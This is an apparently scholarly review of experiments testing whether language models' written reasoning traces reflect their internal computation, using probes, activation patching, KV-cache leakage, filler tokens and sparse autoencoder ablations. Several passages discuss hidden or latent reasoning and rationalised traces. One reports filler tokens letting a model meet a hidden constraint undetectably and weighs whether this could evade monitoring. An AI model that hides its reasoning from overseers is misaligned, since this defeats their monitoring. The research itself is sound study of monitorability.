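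#### Cutting and corrupting the supposedly idle steps

The team's paired truncation test is more informative. They took 2,088 traces in which only the confabulated-step detector had fired strongly, cut each one at a confabulated step, and forced the model to answer. For comparison, they also cut each trace one or two steps away and at a random step. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher after the cut at the confabulated step than after the random cut, and 2.8 points higher than after the nearby cut.

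The comparison with a random cut makes the result look stronger than it is, because the team chose the confabulated step with the highest probability for the correct answer, while a random cut may fall before the model has made any progress on the problem. The nearby cut is a fairer control. The advantage over it was 8.0 points on a logical deduction task and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, but roughly zero on the MATH-500 competition problems and GPQA-Diamond. The test therefore gives no evidence that these steps are especially dispensable on the harder sets. It also compares one cut with another, so it doesn't measure what the deleted text contributed to the full trace.

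In a second test, the team kept the trace at full length and replaced one step with text from another trace. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while replacing another step in the same trace lowered it by about 2 points. This supports the team's view that the model uses confabulated steps less, although replacing almost any single step evidently had little effect on accuracy.

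#### What the logit lens misses

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tracks the timing of an answer token and may miss answers that the model represents in a more complex form or across several tokens. Patchscopes, another way of reading hidden states, detected the correct answer on about 24% of steps where the logit lens did not.

In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-14B was solving for the smallest value of an expression and wrote out an inequality proving that it was at least 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". The model had already written out the mathematical work before the probability rose, so the lens seems to have detected that the model was about to write "16" rather than that it had solved the problem.

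The team also removed the answer token's direction from the hidden states, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. That figure is the highest across several settings and comes from only 20 questions. At the higher settings, the method reverses and enlarges the direction it is supposed to remove, and some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but this result is poor evidence that the answer was fixed early in the trace.

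### Arithmetic that takes shape in the trace

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, found that the answers were barely readable from the models' hidden states before the trace began. They used small symbolic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Given three worked examples, the models copied out the equations and solved them in a fixed order, with nearly perfect accuracy. The team trained a separate linear probe for each variable, token position and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No arithmetic expression appeared in both sets, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising sums.

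On problems of this form, the best probe before the trace recovered A in only 17.8–26.0% of cases across nine models. Five of the nine scored exactly 17.8%, which suggests that those probes detected no information about A and always output the most common value. During the trace, accuracy rose to at least 93% in every model and to 100% in eight of the nine. B, which takes one addition to compute, was partly readable before the trace, with an accuracy of 29–67%.

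The team then used activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B, copying hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another while keeping the written text fixed. This changed the final answer only when the copied states came from the answer's own position or from the most recent place where the text gave the value needed for the answer. To write "A = 6", the model relied on the "A = 1 + 5" just before it. Copying hidden states from the original problem statement did not change the answer, even though a probe could often read B from them.

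Kudo and colleagues conclude that these traces faithfully reflect the computation. The patching supports this for the task they studied. The low early probe scores alone would not prove that the model hadn't computed A, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The task also makes this result more likely, because the examples taught the models to write down every intermediate value. Natural questions rarely come with such a format.

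### Which kind of difficulty matters

These findings are consistent if early probing depends on how much the model can do before it writes. R1 can often recall the answer to an MMLU question, so the probe finds it at once. The symbolic sums are easy, but they need several operations in sequence, and the models did those one at a time in the trace. Accuracy with a trace is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for this purpose, and accuracy without one is better. In the study by Cox and colleagues, accuracy without a trace was lowest on logical deduction, where the early probes were also weakest.

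One result from Li and colleagues seems to contradict this. They report that hidden states and text agree least where traces help most, with a correlation of −0.42. But the pattern depends on one task, ProsQA, without which the correlation is +0.09. The ProsQA results are also puzzling, because the models were almost always wrong without a trace and right over 94% of the time with one, yet in one example the lens showed the model firmly committed to the correct answer after the first step. Perhaps that step provided most of what the model needed to answer, or perhaps the lens was detecting something less than a solution.

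In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested the role of difficulty by changing the text. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table gives each model's ordinary accuracy, followed by the share of planted errors that led to a wrong final answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

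| Model | GSM8K word problems | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through to the answer more often on datasets where the model was less accurate. Because the kinds of error differed between datasets, Jia and Mu also ran versions with matched error types. Changed numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Within MMLU, which has the same format throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. In a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, but this was still above the 15% they found on MMLU.

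The distilled reasoning model is an exception to this pattern. It was less accurate than Llama on GSM8K but carried through fewer errors, probably because it learned to check its work during training. So accuracy alone doesn't predict how much a model will rely on a planted step.

The low rate on GSM8K is weak evidence for Jia and Mu's claim that the model bypasses its reasoning there, because the model still has the question and can write new, correct steps after the planted error. When Ye and colleagues made models answer such problems immediately after a late error, with no chance to correct it, the correct answer lost most of its lead. The models probably do use written arithmetic on these problems, but they don't depend on any particular piece of it when they can redo it.

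The high rate on global facts may have a different cause. Writing more can't do much to help a model work out a fact it doesn't remember. If a planted sentence confidently names the wrong option, a model that is unsure of the answer may adopt that option. A planted error that carries through to the answer shows that the text can influence it, but the model could have either calculated with the text or repeated a claim from it.

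### Readable information may go unused

As with active features, information that a probe can read may play no part in producing the answer. Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's hidden states around the planted error to predict what the model would do next. The best probe was 86.2% accurate at identifying cases where the error would carry through. But steering along the direction a probe had found did not reliably change the model's behaviour at any strength, across 11,556 generated continuations. Steering along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases in which the error had carried through.

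The first version of their probes learned from labels based on keywords such as "wait" and sorted the model's behaviour into three types with 99.9% accuracy. With labels from a language model judge, the same probes on the same hidden states reached 75.0%. Much of the original accuracy had come from recognising the type of planted error, which the keyword rule had mixed up with the model's response.

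*ChainSearch* (2026) reports that, on a synthetic reasoning task, the correctness of the final answer became easier to predict from the hidden states as the trace went on. However, the direction that best predicts correctness may not be the best one for steering.

Failed steering doesn't prove that a model ignores the information either. Adding one direction everywhere is a crude intervention, and the model may hold the same information in several places or in a form that no single direction captures. In the exam question, a probe might give option C a 95% probability before the trace begins. Like a forced answer, that result wouldn't show why the model favoured C, and the trace could still change the answer.

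## Removing the reasoning text while keeping the computation behind it

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states without showing that the model uses it. Researchers can better test whether it does by separating each written token's text from the hidden states that later tokens attend to through the KV cache. If the trace for the exam question includes the sentence "Option A fails because the law changed in 1998", the hidden states for that sentence may also encode the supervisor's preference for C.

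In ordinary use, a model's cached states depend only on the tokens up to that point, so a researcher who discards the cache and runs the same model over the same text gets the same cache back, apart from rounding. To separate the states from the text, the researcher has to intervene. They can hide some text after its states have influenced other states, copy states into a run that lacks the text, damage the states but leave the words, or replace the words with meaningless ones in the same positions.

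### Recomputing the states behind a summary

The KV cache test in *MEMENTO* takes the first approach. Kontonis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 31,000 traces divided into summarised blocks. At first the model could attend to everything. In a second stage, it could no longer attend to a block once that block's summary was complete, so it learned to continue from the question, the earlier summaries and the block it was writing.

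The team then ran this trained model in two ways on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. In the normal condition, the software hid each finished block but kept the summary's stored keys and values, which the model had computed while it could still attend to the block. Accuracy was 66.1%. In the other condition, the model wrote each summary in the same way, but the software discarded the cache and recomputed it from the question and the summaries alone. Accuracy fell to 50.8%.

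The first figure comes from 64 attempts per problem and the second from only eight, or 240 in total. The sampling error for 240 attempts is about three percentage points at most, so the gap is too large to be noise. The software keeps each summary's wording when it recomputes the states, but the model then writes the next block from different states, so the text of the two runs can diverge from there. The 15-point gap is the accumulated effect of many such changes.

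To find out what the stored states hold that the summary text leaves out, the team planted a random five-digit passcode in one block of a trace and trained a small network to read the digits from stored keys and values. Using those of the block's summary, which did not mention the passcode, the network recovered 65% of digits in Qwen3-8B and 71% in Qwen3-32B, where guessing gives 10%. Using those of the next summary, written after the block was removed, it still recovered 27% and 23%. Accuracy was exactly at chance for the summary before the block, which was written before the passcode appeared.

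A passcode has no bearing on a mathematics problem, so this result shows what the states can carry rather than what the model used. The leakage doesn't seem to depend on the special training. In a tiny model built to test this, the amount of leakage stayed about the same throughout training, while accuracy on the task rose from 77% to 95%. Information leaks forward whenever a model computes one token's states with access to an earlier token.

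The 15-point drop is harder to generalise because this model had learned to continue from summaries whose states were computed while the blocks were visible. Some of the loss may come from using recomputed states, which the model had not been trained on, rather than from missing information. A fair comparison would need a second model trained from the start on recomputed summaries.

The recomputation removed the influence of blocks that the model had written in ordinary language, so the test doesn't show that the extra information was secret reasoning. Those blocks are visible in the full trace, but someone who reads only the summaries would miss something that affects the answer.

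### Copying one hidden state into a run without a trace

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a reasoning trace into a run that didn't contain the reasoning text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K twice, once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt asking for only the final number. They then copied the hidden state of a single token in the trace, at one layer, over the state at the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer. The model then continued normally for up to 400 tokens. They repeated this for every token in the trace and about half the layers.

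Without a patch, Llama answered 8.7% of problems correctly from the direct prompt and Qwen answered 19.8%. In both models, at least one patch led to the correct answer for over 99% of problems, including most of those where the trace had gone wrong. In Llama, only six problems with a wrong trace had no successful patch.

The 99% figure counts a problem as solved if any one of thousands of patches works. A 200-token trace patched at 17 layers allows 3,400 attempts. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. Patches on the same problem aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a figure near 99% is possible even when individual patches rarely work. Individual patches succeeded about 20–35% of the time, depending on the layer. When the trace was wrong, the average success rate was 12.6%.

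#### What the model writes after the patch

The model often wrote new reasoning after the patch, despite the instruction to show no steps. The table gives the main kinds of response for Llama. The shares don't add up to 100% because the table leaves out empty responses, garbled responses and text without an answer.

| Response after the patch | Share, states from the first quarter of the trace | Share, states from the last quarter | Correct overall |
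|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| A number alone | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only a number, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more often than with no patch. By these figures, roughly nine in ten of the successful patches from the first quarter worked by making the model write out at least part of the solution. The copied state didn't need to contain the answer, because the problem was still in the prompt and the model could solve it again.

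For states from the last quarter, number-only responses were correct 15.3% of the time and made up about a third of the successes, so some late states probably do carry an answer or something close to it.

The results by layer also suggest that much of the effect is a change of format. A patch at the last layer can directly change only the first word of the response, because no later layer processes the copied state and later tokens use keys and values computed before the patch. But in Qwen, patching the last layer had the highest success rate, at 35.3%. Opening the response with an ordinary word instead of a digit may be enough to start the model reasoning.

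This explains some of the successes from wrong traces. One problem asks for the profit on a house that was bought for $80,000, repaired for $50,000, and rose 150% in value. Llama's trace reached the wrong answer, $120,000. When the team copied the last-layer state from the verb "increases" in that trace, the response began "increases the value of the house to $200,000" and ended with the correct profit, $70,000. In another problem, the trace miscalculated 60 × 60 × 4 as 144,000, and after a patch the model wrote a single equation with the right result. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the solution can persist in the hidden states of a failed trace. A fresh attempt at the problem would explain both results equally well.

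The kinds of token that worked best also fit this explanation. In Llama, verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, and numbers used as inputs to a calculation only 13.2%. If the states mainly supplied stored results, we might expect the numbers to do better. With generous limits on response length, patching one fixed place near the start of the trace solved 71–80% of problems, not far below the 84.6% that Llama solved with ordinary reasoning.

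#### The random-vector control

To check that the content of the copied state matters, the team replaced it with a random vector of the same length. Of about 65,000 patches that had succeeded in Llama, from 100 problems, 20.7% still succeeded with the random vector. When the team changed the state only partially, 82.5% still succeeded with a vector that had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, and 33.3% with one that had a similarity of 0.25.

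The direction of the state clearly matters. But we can't compare the control's 20.7% with the 20–35% success rate for all patches, because the team applied the control only to patches that had already worked. They excluded failed patches because noise might turn some into successes by chance, but a baseline needs to include those chance successes. A more informative control would copy a state from the trace of a different problem. If that worked nearly as well, the state would be supplying a way of responding rather than a solution to this problem.

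### Patching many attention heads, and patching from the wrong question

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran that control with a different design in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They copied the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that look up information from earlier tokens. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 short word problems from the SVAMP collection.

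They first tested every head at every token of a trace, copying its output into a direct-answer run just after the words "The answer is". Patching a single head made no meaningful difference. The team then grouped the trace's tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and patched all of them together. They compared the model's next-token predictions with those from the run with a trace using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and about 0.69 for completely different ones.

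Without a patch, the average divergence was 0.387. Patching heads from the same problem's trace reduced it to 0.242, and patching heads from another problem's trace reduced it to 0.259, almost 90% as large a reduction. The other problem had different people, objects and numbers, so most of the patch's effect can't have come from the solution to the problem at hand. Dura and colleagues suggest that the heads carry reusable support for reasoning. The patch may also have supplied little more than a signal that a worked solution had ended and a number should come next.

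Patching can move a run closer to the trace run without producing the correct answer. When heads were chosen for their effect on answering correctly, patching from the same problem recovered only 18% of the difference in the correct answer's lead over the strongest alternative.

The team's other control replaced the copied outputs with random ones, which did not reproduce the improvement. This matters because the team chose the heads for each problem by how well those heads moved that same problem's output, which would make even a useless method look somewhat effective. The random control went through a similar selection and still failed, but it had fewer options to select from. It used one random vector per head, while the real search could choose among the parts of speech in the trace.

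Dura and colleagues then set the selected heads' outputs to zero to see whether the model needed them. The table gives accuracy on bare equations, word problems answered directly and word problems answered with a trace. The two middle rows show accuracy after zeroing the heads that had brought the model's predictions closest to those of the trace run.

| Heads set to zero | Equations | Direct answer | With a trace |
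|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 31% | 66% |
| Selected with real trace outputs | 9% | 13% | 0% |
| Selected with random outputs | 19% | 6% | 13% |
| Picked at random | 34% | 16% | 38% |

Removing the selected heads eliminated all 21 correct answers the model gave with a trace, while removing an equal number of random heads left 12. But removing the heads the team had selected with random outputs was nearly as damaging, and it hurt direct answers more. Both searches may have found heads that the output is generally sensitive to. The damaged model also failed in ways that had little to do with reasoning, such as omitting the phrase "The answer is" or mixing in numbers from the worked example in the prompt. The experiments used 32 problems and one very small model, and the patching results are more informative than the ablations.

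### Zeroing the states behind a written step

The reverse experiment leaves the words of a step in place and removes the hidden states behind them. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, included a version of this test as one of six components of a broader score. They split each trace into sentences and estimated which ones most influenced the answer, using the gradient, which measures how much a small change in a hidden state would alter the answer's probability. They then zeroed the hidden states of the top two sentences at layer 18 and let the model continue. For comparison, they did the same to another sentence at a similar position in the trace.

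The position-matched control is a good idea because damage near the end of a trace might affect the answer more, regardless of the sentence's content. The results showed almost no difference between the supposedly important sentences and the control. The comparison was possible in 488 of 1,200 cases in the main set of runs, and in 86% of those the two had exactly the same effect on accuracy. Of the remaining 70 cases, 33 differed in the expected direction and 37 in the opposite one. In a second set of runs with different software, 94% of the comparisons showed no difference.

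Singh and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from this about which steps matter, because the model could still reach its answer in several ways. Later tokens could still attend to the sentence's keys and values in layers up to the eighteenth, and all the other sentences remained intact. The team also kept the trace through its last step before letting the model continue, so a stated answer was normally still there to copy. Many of the answers were also wrong before the intervention. Both tested models, variants of Qwen3-4B, scored only 40% on GSM8K with a trace, compared with 89% for the older Qwen 2.5 7B in the study by Mehrafarin and colleagues. An answer that starts out wrong will usually stay wrong, which also produces a difference of zero.

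### Answering without a trace

All these experiments start from a gap between how well a model performs with and without written reasoning. The size of that gap limits how much the trace, or anything copied from it, can explain.

| Model and task | Direct answer | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 8.7% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 19.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct, StrategyQA | 66% | 76% |
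| Qwen3-4B Thinking, StrategyQA | 56% | 78% |

StrategyQA questions require combining several facts, but the answers are yes or no, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the Thinking model, which learned to reason in writing before it answers, shows very little ability to answer them without its trace.

Getting a reasoning model to answer directly is itself an intervention. When Singh and colleagues told the Thinking model not to reason about GSM8K problems, it still wrote 575 tokens on average. They had to start its response with an invented thought, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", followed by the marker that ends the reasoning phase. Its median response was then six tokens long. Accuracy measured this way may understate what the model could do if it had learned to answer directly.

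Despite its title, the same study doesn't show that models reason silently when nobody asks for a trace. Its main score compares a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt with its behaviour when told to reason or not to. But the models normally wrote out their reasoning under the neutral prompt, so a resemblance to explicit reasoning is unsurprising. On StrategyQA, the median response under that prompt was 254 tokens for the Instruct model and 1,012 for the Thinking model.

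Some larger models can do hard calculations without writing out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda found that Qwen3.5-397B, shown ten worked examples, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplication problems right when it had to answer immediately. The same model scored close to zero on a chain of nested arithmetic operations. The researchers expect developers to try to improve models' ability to answer directly, because short responses are cheaper to serve and competitors can't copy reasoning that never appears in the output.

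### Replacing the reasoning with filler

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from giving a model extra tokens that contained no reasoning, in their case dots. Baherwani and colleagues tested the idea again on 13 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The models had to multiply four-digit numbers, evaluate an expression with five to seven nested operations, and count the variables assigned in a short piece of code. They had to answer immediately after either the question or a fixed passage of filler, such as animal names, digits of pi or Fibonacci numbers.

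The filler was the same for every problem, so its words couldn't contain anything about the answer. Many models still did better with it, by up to 13 percentage points. That is the largest gain across many models and tasks and 17 kinds of filler, and picking the largest favours lucky results. But each condition used the same 1,000 problems, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of even six or seven points, so the effect is real for at least some combinations of model, task and filler.

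The effect of filler is also inconsistent. For Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting variables and none helped with nested arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds that helped most when the prompt had no worked examples hurt performance when the prompt had ten, and vice versa. For Qwen3.5-397B, Fibonacci numbers raised multiplication accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it from about 90% to nearly zero because they made the model abandon the short answer format and write long responses.

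#### What the filler positions do

The obvious explanation is that each filler token gives the model another position at which to compute something about the problem, and later tokens can use the result through the hidden states there. This would allow more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. The filler words are fixed in advance, so a result from a late layer can't return to an early one by becoming the next word, as it can in a real trace. That might be why filler had no effect for Qwen3-235B on nested arithmetic, where each operation needs the previous result, although Baherwani and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to the model's very low accuracy on the task.

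They tested the explanation by masking attention, since the filler positions can work on the problem only if they can attend to it. On multiplication without worked examples, the gain remained even when the filler couldn't attend to anything before it, including the question, so the filler positions can't have computed anything about the particular numbers there. The team suggests that the filler may instead change how attention is distributed or shift the answer to a more favourable position. In their masking experiments, they found no single mechanism that held across tasks and kinds of filler.

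The variable-counting task gives stronger evidence for hidden computation. Probes could predict the correct answer from the filler's hidden states. From layer 15 onwards, they were more accurate when the filler was animal names, which helped the model a lot, than when it was Fibonacci numbers, which helped only a little. This shows that information about the answer reaches the filler positions, but not that the model uses the information there.

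The team also copied hidden states from a run with animal names into one with Fibonacci numbers. Copying them anywhere in layers 0–30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. This doesn't necessarily mean that the useful computation happens early, because early hidden states mostly reflect which word is at each position, and the patch may do little more than swap one list of words for the other. Copying them at layer 70 or above, where hidden states should hold the results of any computation, made the model worse.

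In another experiment, filler allowed Claude Opus 4.5 to satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint on its answers without losing accuracy on its main task. A reader could not have seen from the output how it did so. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that a model could use filler to escape monitoring in a realistic case of misbehaviour. Training doesn't yet seem to make the ability much stronger. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences about which filler to write, but the benefit had disappeared by the time they tested it.

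### Tokens as state, and reasoning as latent

*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating a reasoning trace as the state of a computation rather than as an explanation. A model starts computing each new token with only the tokens so far, so those tokens have to carry whatever it needs from earlier steps. They can carry that information well and still mislead someone who reads them as an account of how the model reached its answer.

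For an ordinary model, this agrees with the point that the cache can always be rebuilt from the text. But *MEMENTO* shows that once the blocks are hidden, the remaining text is not the complete state, and treating it as complete lowers the score by 15 points. A token that carries state can also be a good explanation. In the arithmetic problems that Kudo and colleagues studied, "A = 1 + 5" was both the value the model used next and a correct description of what it was doing. The proposal explains how a token can serve one of these functions without the other, but not how often this happens.

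Wang's *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* makes the stronger claim that reasoning happens in a model's hidden states rather than in its written trace. In one sense this must be true, because a model uses its hidden states to choose every word of the trace. A testable version of the claim is that the content of the written steps matters less than the hidden computation around them.

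The experiments with filler and copied states give this only modest support. They show that hidden states can carry useful information that the nearby words omit, and that a model can sometimes benefit from tokens with no relevant content. But the best gain from filler was 13 points, while real traces raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 70 points or more. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. In the patching experiments, a model that received a state from a trace was much more likely to succeed when it wrote the steps out again than when it answered at once. If the states contained the finished reasoning, the model should often have been able to answer at once.

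None of this rules out latent reasoning on problems a model can solve without a trace, or in models far larger than those whose internals researchers can examine. Written steps may also substitute for internal ones, in which case a model would rely more on hidden computation as it became more capable.

### When the intervention changes the mechanism

Researchers at Brown University object that all these methods, by intervening on the model, can change the mechanism under study. An experimenter wants to know how the intact model reached its answer, but observes how a modified model reaches one.

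Llama answered directly before the patch and often reasoned in writing afterwards, so its success is evidence about a process that the patch started. The word lists that broke Qwen3.5-397B's answer format had a similar effect, as did the head ablation that stopped a model from writing "The answer is". In *MEMENTO*, the change came earlier, when training taught the model to depend on summaries. A model without that training might store less in a summary's states or make less use of what it stores.

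Copying a smaller part of the hidden state, such as a few sparse autoencoder features, reduces the disturbance but doesn't remove the problem. Recording what else the model does after an intervention helps, as Mehrafarin and colleagues did when they sorted its responses. Accuracy alone would have made the patches look like a transfer of stored solutions. Varying the strength of the change also helps, because a sudden switch in the kind of response at some strength would suggest that the model had moved to a different way of solving the problem. Researchers could check for this with Mehrafarin and colleagues' partly randomised vectors by sorting the responses at each level of similarity as well as counting the correct ones.

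## Ablating internal features found by sparse autoencoders

Copying or zeroing a whole hidden state changes all the information in it. A sparse autoencoder allows a more selective change. In the exam question, it might let a researcher remove the supervisor's preference for C from a hidden state and leave the facts about the law in place.

### How to subtract one feature

Researchers train the autoencoder on a large number of hidden states from one layer of a model. Its encoder turns a hidden state *r* into a long list of activations *a*, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of *r* from them:

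*a* = σ(*W*_enc *r* + *b*_enc)

*r̂* = *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching activation is the amount of that direction in the hidden state. The function σ sets most activations to zero, so only some tens of features out of many thousands are active at once. To ablate feature *i*, the researcher subtracts its direction *w*ᵢ, multiplied by its activation:

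*r*′ = *r* − *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (3.9, 2.3), and ignore the constant *b*_dec. The autoencoder finds a "supervisor" feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 2, and a "law changed" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 3. Together they make (3.8, 2.4), which misses the true state by (0.1, −0.1). Subtracting the supervisor feature from the true state leaves (1.9, 2.3), which still contains the law feature and the small error.

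The autoencoder's reconstruction error stays in the hidden state after every ablation. If the autoencoder has captured a concept only partly, the rest can still influence the answer, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

### Features shared by two routes to the same answer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues made the most direct use of this method on reasoning traces, ablating features that were active both with and without a trace. They used Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma-2 models and two Qwen3 models, with autoencoders published by other teams. Their datasets were GSM8K and three multiple-choice sets: LogiQA, ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA, which asks about elementary science.

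Each model handled each question twice. In the direct run it answered at once. In the traced run it wrote a trace, then read the question and the trace together and answered. The team took the hidden state at the position where the model was about to answer and encoded it with the same autoencoder in both runs, so that a given feature number meant the same thing in each. They subtracted every shared feature from the direct run at one layer and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

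Δ*p* = P(answer, intact state) − P(answer, ablated state)

They then did this at the other layers, and in the traced run as well.

The team also measured the overlap between the two runs in three ways. If three features have activations (4, 3, 0) in the direct run and (4, 0, 3) in the traced run, the cosine similarity of the two lists is 16/25, or 0.64. The Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number active in either run, is 1/3. For the features active in the direct run, recall divides their total activation in the traced run by their total in the direct run, which gives 4/7, or 0.57.

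The table gives the average Δ*p* across layers in the direct run. The second figure in each cell comes from a control that removed unshared features until the hidden state had changed by about the same amount.

| Model | LogiQA | OpenbookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15, 0.07 | 0.28, 0.14 | 0.37, 0.17 | 0.04, 0.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51, 0.11 | 0.59, 0.07 | 0.80, 0.07 | 0.16, 0.03 |
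| Qwen3-8B | 0.64, 0.14 | 0.80, 0.17 | 0.92, 0.14 | 0.17, 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20, 0.02 | 0.28, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.36, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.07 | 0.81, 0.07 | 0.12, 0.03 |

Wang and colleagues treat a larger Δ*p* as a sign of a more faithful trace, and report that larger models are generally more faithful. But Δ*p* can't exceed the answer's original probability. It can reach 0.95 for a model that gives its answer a 95% probability, but only 0.20 for one that gives it 20%. Part of the difference between models, and between datasets, may therefore reflect confidence. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues also compare the Qwen3 models on LogiQA by dividing Δ*p* by the drop from removing every active feature. The larger model still scores higher, but only by 0.96 to 0.90.

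#### Why overlap hardly predicts the effect

To compare overlap with causal effect, the team split the cases into high and low at the median of each measure. If the two were unrelated, about half of the cases with high overlap would also have a high Δ*p*. The actual share was 54%, or 1.08 times the base rate. This ratio, called the lift, ranged from 0.94 to 1.18 across the 20 pairings of model and dataset.

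Part of the reason is that an active feature needn't be a cause, as with the "Spanish" feature earlier. But overlap also varies very little, because both runs contain the same question and are about to produce the same answer, so they are bound to be quite similar. For Llama on LogiQA, the cosine similarity averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so it can't predict much. Δ*p* can also vary too little to be useful. Its median for both Qwen3 models on ARC-Easy rounds to 1.00, so splitting those cases at the median separates almost nothing. The lift is therefore a poor estimate of how strongly the two quantities would be related if both varied more.

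### How well the controls work

The team compared the shared features with four other sets. In each case *k* is the number of shared features:

- **Condition A** removes *k* random features that were active in only one of the two runs.
- **Condition B** removes *k* random features that were active only in the direct run.
- **Condition C** draws on the same features as B, but matches the size of the change to the hidden state. This is the control in the table.
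- **Condition D** removes the shared features together with *k* features that were active only in the direct run.

In the Qwen3 and Gemma models, conditions A to C did far less damage than removing the shared features, so the choice of features matters. But these controls are weaker than they seem, because there were often too few unshared features to match the number of shared ones. In 12 of the 20 pairings, the direct run had fewer unshared features than shared ones on average. Llama on ARC-Easy averaged 13.5 shared features and 5.2 unshared ones. Condition B, which could remove only the unshared ones, caused a drop of 0.195, compared with 0.371 for removing the full shared set, so removing unshared features did at least as much damage per feature.

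Condition A has a different flaw, which is that about half of its features were active only in the traced run. Their activation in the direct run is zero, so subtracting them there should change nothing. The team used such features separately to check their code, and the average drop was between 0.008 and 0.096 instead of exactly zero, so small differences elsewhere in the results deserve some suspicion.

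Condition D tests whether the shared features account for the whole effect. Ablating the extra features as well changed the drop by 0.006 to 0.12, which the team calls negligible. For Llama on LogiQA, the change was 0.068, nearly half of the 0.145 drop from ablating the shared features alone. The condition can't show much for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, because ablating the shared features had already removed almost all the probability.

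Wang and colleagues also removed the *k* most active features in the direct run, whether shared or not. This did only slightly more damage than removing the shared set (0.935 against 0.924 for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy). They infer that reuse identifies important features about as well as activation strength does. A simpler explanation is that strongly active features are more likely to appear in both runs, so the two sets largely overlap.

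The results by layer are harder to reconcile with the idea that Δ*p* measures reasoning. The drop usually peaked in middle-to-late layers, but in the Qwen3 models ablating after the first layer caused about as large a drop as ablating later, and Gemma-2-2B's largest drop on ARC-Easy, 0.615, came at the first layer. By that point, only one layer has had the chance to move information from the question to the answer position, so the hidden state there can hardly contain a reason for choosing B. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the Qwen3 models the link between trace and answer forms early and then persists. It seems more likely that removing half the active features at the answer position disrupts something basic, such as the information that an answer comes next.

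### A reason for the answer, or the answer itself

Wang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without a reasoning trace, to avoid confusing faithfulness with the accuracy that a trace adds. But this excludes every case where the trace changed the answer, which is where the written reasoning most clearly had an effect.

It also means that when both runs are about to produce "B", their hidden states probably share features that make "B" more likely, and removing those features will make "B" less likely. If a model picked B immediately and then invented an argument for it, its two runs would share these features, its Δ*p* would be high, and its trace would count as faithful by this measure. Wang and colleagues suggest that a low Δ*p* may signal rationalisation, but rationalisation could just as well produce a high one.

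In an appendix, the researchers address the objection that the features might just encode the answer letter. They gave the model each letter from A to D by itself, recorded which features became active, and left those features out of the ablation. On average, 99.7% of the ablation's effect remained, so they conclude that the features encode reasoning and not the letter.

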